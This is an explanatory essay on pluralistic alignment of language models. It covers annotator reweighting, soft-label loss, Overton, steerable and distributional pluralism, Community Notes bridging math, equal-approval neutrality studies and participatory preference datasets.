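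The result of equal weighting also depends on how finely a developer divides people into groups, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works. If the first group above were split into an urban and a rural group with the same views, each of the three groups would get a third of the weight, and support would rise to 53 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Weighting by population avoids this, but a minority that makes up 2 per cent of the population then gets only 2 per cent of the influence.

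A correct overall figure can also hide serious errors. In another of their examples, one group chooses an option 80 per cent of the time, a second group of equal size chooses it 20 per cent of the time, and a model swaps the two figures. The overall figure is still 50 per cent, so a developer who checked only that would miss the error.

### Soft labels

Reweighting doesn't help if the dataset then reduces every disagreement to a majority label. Soft-label training keeps the whole split. The loss is

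L = −Σ p_c log q_c

where p_c is the share of annotators who chose label c and q_c is the probability the model gives it. For a comment that 60 per cent of annotators call sexist, this becomes −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is lowest when q is exactly 0.6. With the majority label, the loss is just −log q, which falls from 0.51 at q = 0.6 to 0.01 at q = 0.99. The same comment and the same annotators therefore train one model to report a divided public and the other to be certain.

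A developer can get much the same effect as training on the full split of annotators' labels by drawing one annotator's label at random each time the comment comes up, because the loss averaged over many draws is the same. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares the two methods.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach by training small classifiers on three datasets with several annotators per item. Compared with majority labels, soft labels reduced the divergence between the classifiers' probabilities and the annotators' choices by 13 per cent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, 16 per cent on politeness and 32 per cent on ambiguous photographs. The abstract gives 32 per cent as the average reduction, but the paper's results support that figure only for the photographs. Accuracy rose from 51.8 to 55.3 per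 cent on the sentence test and hardly changed on the other two. The study did not include a chat model.

Soft labels also protect small minorities better than some measures of success do. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a question on which people split 70, 20 and 10 per cent among three answers, while a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. Only a tenth of the probability is in the wrong place, but the model has erased the answer of one person in ten. The soft-label loss would be infinite, because it uses the logarithm of the model's probability for each answer, and the logarithm of zero is negative infinity.

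With only three annotators, though, a soft label can be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, so it can't match a true share of 0.6. The resulting errors average out over many similar comments but can be large for a single rare one. The split also doesn't show why people disagreed. The 40 per cent in the minority might be careless annotators, or they might be most of the men on the panel. To tell which, researchers need a dataset that keeps each person's label separately.

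### Three forms of pluralism

A classifier can report disagreement as a number, but a chatbot has to respond in text. Pluralistic alignment means training or designing a model to represent several legitimate viewpoints instead of one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it. The table uses invented answers and percentages to illustrate each form on one question, whether Germany should relax its rules on quiet Sundays.

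| Form | Possible answer | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A range of views in one answer ("Overton" pluralism) | Some people value a shared day of rest. Others work all week and have no other day for repairs. People who rest on Saturday object that the law follows the Christian calendar. | Does it cover the views people actually hold? |
| A view chosen on request ("steerable" pluralism) | Asked for the case made by someone who rests on Saturday: the law protects my neighbours' day of rest but not mine, so let each household choose its own. | Would people with this view recognise it as theirs? |
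| Answers in proportion ("distributional" pluralism) | Over 100 separate runs, 55 answers oppose the change, 30 support it for quiet work only and 15 support it fully. | Do the shares match a survey? |

The first form is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable. Of the three forms, it is the most useful for understanding a dispute, but also the most likely to create false balance. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or large parts of the population would agree with it. Taken literally, the second condition would make the claim that the Earth is 6,000 years old a reasonable answer. The researchers allow for extra restrictions and suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, so a developer would need to settle questions of fact before listing viewpoints.

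Listing more views isn't always better either. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring both coverage, the share of people's views that the answer includes, and validity, the share of the answer's views that people hold. If people hold four views and a model gives three of them plus two that nobody holds, its coverage is 75 per cent and its validity 60 per cent. In their review, only four of the works that met their criteria tested the first form, and all four used a general population. None checked whether an answer covered the views found within a particular country or community, a gap that matters for cultural sensitivity.

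Steering serves a user who asks for a specific perspective, but a model might instead infer the user's identity and answer with the views it associates with their group. The man whose family rests on Saturday resents the Sunday rule, but other Jewish Germans may like a quiet Sunday. A model that inferred his religion and answered accordingly would match his view only by luck and would misrepresent theirs. Letting users name the perspective they want reduces this risk. To check for what remains, Wu and Bodhwani suggest testing questions on which groups hardly differ. If a model's answers for different groups diverge on these questions, it is inventing differences. A change in the answer does not by itself show that steering worked. When Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4, naming Singapore in the prompt slightly reduced its agreement with Singaporeans.

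Answering in proportion suits simulated surveys better than conversation. A user normally sees one answer, so if 15% of people hold a minority view, about 15 users in 100 would receive that view without learning that others exist. Sorensen and colleagues add that such a model would repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, and that a general chatbot has no obvious target population. Still, answering in proportion corrects cultural flattening most directly, because a model that gives everyone the majority answer does not reproduce the population's distribution of views.

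It isn't yet clear that these forms need special training. One earlier method, Modular Pluralism, has a main model draw on smaller ones trained on particular communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to produce several perspectives. But when *VITAL* (2025) tested all three forms on health questions, simple prompting did better than Modular Pluralism. Models can apparently list viewpoints when asked, but they lack evidence about which ones to list.

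### Rewarding agreement across a divide

Preference tuning normally rewards the answer with the most support, whoever gives it. An alternative is to reward answers that people who usually disagree both support, known as bridging. The largest working example is Community Notes on X, where users write notes that add context to misleading posts and other users rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

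r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and i_u is the rater's generosity. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line between two viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining helpfulness is i_n, which is used to decide the note's status. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the main conditions for publication as an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note with an i_n of −0.08 or less counts as not helpful, and notes in between need more ratings.

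The system finds all these numbers by minimising its squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each intercept (μ, i_u and i_n) and 0.03 times the square of each position (f_u and f_n). Because the penalty is five times as large for intercepts, the model attributes support to shared viewpoint wherever possible.

Suppose 20 people, 16 from side A (f_u = 1) and four from side B (f_u = −1), rate each of two notes. Suppose also that μ + i_u is 0.2 for everyone. Each note gets 15 helpful ratings and five unhelpful ones.

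| | Bridging note | One-sided note |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from side A | 12 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Helpful ratings from side B | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Average rating | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| i_n without penalties | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| i_n with penalties | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| i_n with penalties and twice the ratings in the same pattern | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Without penalties, i_n is the average of the two sides' averages, minus 0.2. For the one-sided note, that is (0.94 + 0)/2 − 0.2, or 0.27. The formula gives the two sides equal weight regardless of how many raters each has, much like the reweighting described earlier, except that here the sides are inferred from the ratings. If the raters had been evenly divided, two notes with the same average would have had the same unpenalised i_n, and only the limit on f_n could have distinguished them.

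The table uses the penalty strengths that Laprevotte calculates. The penalty on i_n has the same effect as about nine extra ratings that find nothing helpful in the note, so even the bridging note fails at first. This protects the system from a few enthusiastic or coordinated raters, but it also means that X publishes only about 9 per cent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Among waiting notes that met every other main condition, a third would qualify if they received more ratings like the ones they had, but most of these never do. Meta, which adopted a similar system, publishes 6 per cent.

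A developer could use i_n instead of an average score as the reward in preference tuning. This would help with the fault in Reddit votes, where a large faction can give a comment a high score by itself. But the result would depend on which divide the formula finds. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the algorithm has no preset categories such as liberal and conservative, and learns whatever line best explains the differences between raters. The formula has room for only one such line, which makes it less neutral than it sounds.

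Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found at least two lines of disagreement among raters. The first separates left from right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest along it. The second line improved predictions of held-out ratings about a quarter as much as the first, and a third added almost nothing. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that also divided raters little along the second line, but 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most.

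Adding the second line would not by itself get those notes published, because their i_n is low in both versions of the model, and some of them may deserve a low value. But the one-line version treats a note that divides people by trust as merely unappealing. In a society where the deepest disputes concern religion, caste or language, a system could miss one of those disputes in the same way if most of its raters argued about something else.

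Small communities have a more basic problem, which is a lack of raters. Only 1,921 of the 2.33 million notes in the study were in Greek script, and X published 7.8 per cent of them, compared with 10.9 per cent of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos reweighted the Greek notes to match the usual number of ratings, the rate rose to 11.7 per cent, so the formula doesn't seem to treat Greek notes unfairly. But a statistical adjustment can't get an unrated note published. Among ten language groups, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after the same correction.

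Bridging also works best on topics where people disagree least. X published 27 per cent of notes about scams but under 7 per cent of those about immigration or Israel and Gaza. If used as a training reward, bridging would favour what everyone already accepts. A minority's complaint that most people reject would score badly, even if a culturally sensitive model needs to know about it.

### Equal approval

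Bridging can be more useful when people judge a whole answer instead of a single claim, because they may dislike a view and still approve of an answer that describes it fairly. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval, under which the same percentage of people on each side say the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible. Stray rejects the simpler aim of never changing anyone's mind, because an AI would then have to withhold good arguments.

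The formal version first discards any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. From the remaining answers, it chooses the one with the smallest gap between the sides, |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are their approval scores. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 disputed issues with 7,434 Americans. They took 200 questions from Reddit, many of them angry or loaded, and collected eight answers to each. Participants gave their own position on an issue and then rated one answer without knowing which model wrote it. The balanced answers had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

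| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, told to be balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The gap in approval between the two sides was as small for Grok's default answers as for the balanced ones, but both sides liked the default answers less, which is why the definition requires more than a small gap. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, each side rated it only about 0.06 lower than an answer written to agree with them, so a company would not necessarily drive away partisan users by being fair. Scores are averages on a five-point scale where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75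 means "agree", so 0.68 indicates mild approval, not that 68 per cent of people approved.

The averages also hide some sharp drops in approval. Balance lowered approval by 26 points among conservatives on abortion and by 14 points among liberals on cutting police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". People who see an issue as a matter of basic rights may experience balance as an insult, and an approval score can't show whether they are right.

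The study avoided false balance on facts by using questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Stray and colleagues suspect that their standard would also encourage accuracy, because each side would punish the other's falsehoods. They haven't tested this, and neither side would punish a falsehood that both believe.

They defined the sides separately for each issue by asking people directly. This works better than sorting everyone into liberals and conservatives, because views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to that division. The two sides count equally even if one is much larger, but people within a side can still be outvoted. On the issue of transgender athletes, for example, transgender people are a small part of either side, so both sides could approve of an answer equally while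 most transgender people found it degrading.

### Asking people directly

All these methods depend on who takes part and what they can choose from. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. The British user who hated the vote for Brexit was one of the participants. They chose their own subjects, though the instructions encouraged them to discuss their values or something that people in their community disagree about. They rated up to four answers to their opening message on a scale from 1 to 100. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in half of the conversations, about four times the share in Dolci Instruct.

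PRISM links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so a developer can reweight the ratings, compare groups or study individuals instead of relying on one average. The British and American samples roughly match census figures for age, sex and ethnicity. But all participants had to speak English, and as a whole they were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

The answers people are asked to rate can also be too similar. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study led by Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers written to reflect different values. For someone struggling with a loss, for example, one answer might offer the comfort of faith and another might say that healing takes time. Preferences varied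 widely within every country, but 21 leading models almost always gave secular answers that emphasised self-expression. The range of the models' answers in English covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

If all four candidate answers are secular, a religious participant's choice between them can't reveal a wish for a religious one. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues trained models on PRISM's original answers, the models learned traditional values poorly, even though 21 systems had supplied the candidates. Reweighting or soft labels would not have helped, because neither adds the missing answers. Asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" worked much better, raising the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent. The team then used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons in the same five countries, and released them publicly.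 An automatic judge with 80 to 91 per cent accuracy classified the models' answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be explained by the judge's errors.

The public can also help write the rules a model follows. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The rankings matched about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were about political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, topics where cultural sensitivity is hardest. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and rejected or postponed others.

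The 80 per cent figure probably overstates public consent. OpenAI chose the prompts, participants had to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States. The ranking model had been trained on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the rules. Although the project was meant to broaden the rules, it concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

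A smaller group can discuss a divisive issue instead of voting on it. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) used bridging in conversations between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders to find statements that both groups supported. Unlike most annotators of posts about the conflict, the participants had lived with it. But peacebuilders are unusually willing to look for agreement, so others on either side may not accept the statements they support.

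### Who has authority over which dispute

In all these projects, participants advise and the developer decides. OpenAI reasonably defends this by arguing that someone who judges one answer at a time can't see what happens when a model gives millions of them, for instance in targeted political persuasion. But the company also chose the questions, interpreted the replies and did not check its final proposals with the people who had inspired them. It acknowledges that a largely automated process may not seem legitimate. A developer could partly address these concerns by publishing each rejected proposal with the reason for rejecting it, and by letting participants confirm that a proposed rule matches what they meant.

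No single group should define sensitivity for every subject, because the four kinds of dispute call for different authorities. Evidence should settle factual disputes, so soft labels and equal approval are the wrong tools for them, and bridging helps only when the raters on both sides know the evidence.

No expert can settle a dispute over values, so the best guide to the main positions is a representative panel from the society concerned. A user who asks an open question about Brexit needs a range of views in one answer, and a good test of that answer's fairness is whether Leave and Remain supporters approve of it equally. If the user asks what the British think, the answer should give the share of people who hold each view.

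Disputes over meaning need more detailed labels. Bridging requires a reading that both sides accept, and "from the river to the sea" probably has none, although both sides' readings are real. Averaging would label the phrase half hateful, which is not what anyone means by it. A dataset should keep a separate soft label for each setting in which the phrase appears. People who use the phrase and people it is aimed at both know things about it that a general panel doesn't.

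Reweighting can't settle who speaks for a group, because the weights already assume who belongs to it and which divisions matter. A national panel on Queensland's ban would include very few Palestinians or Jews, so a developer would have to recruit more of both, including people outside the established organisations, and report their answers separately. That would show how much people within each community disagree. But no one on the panel would have a mandate to speak for the others, so the model would still need to attribute the views in its answers.
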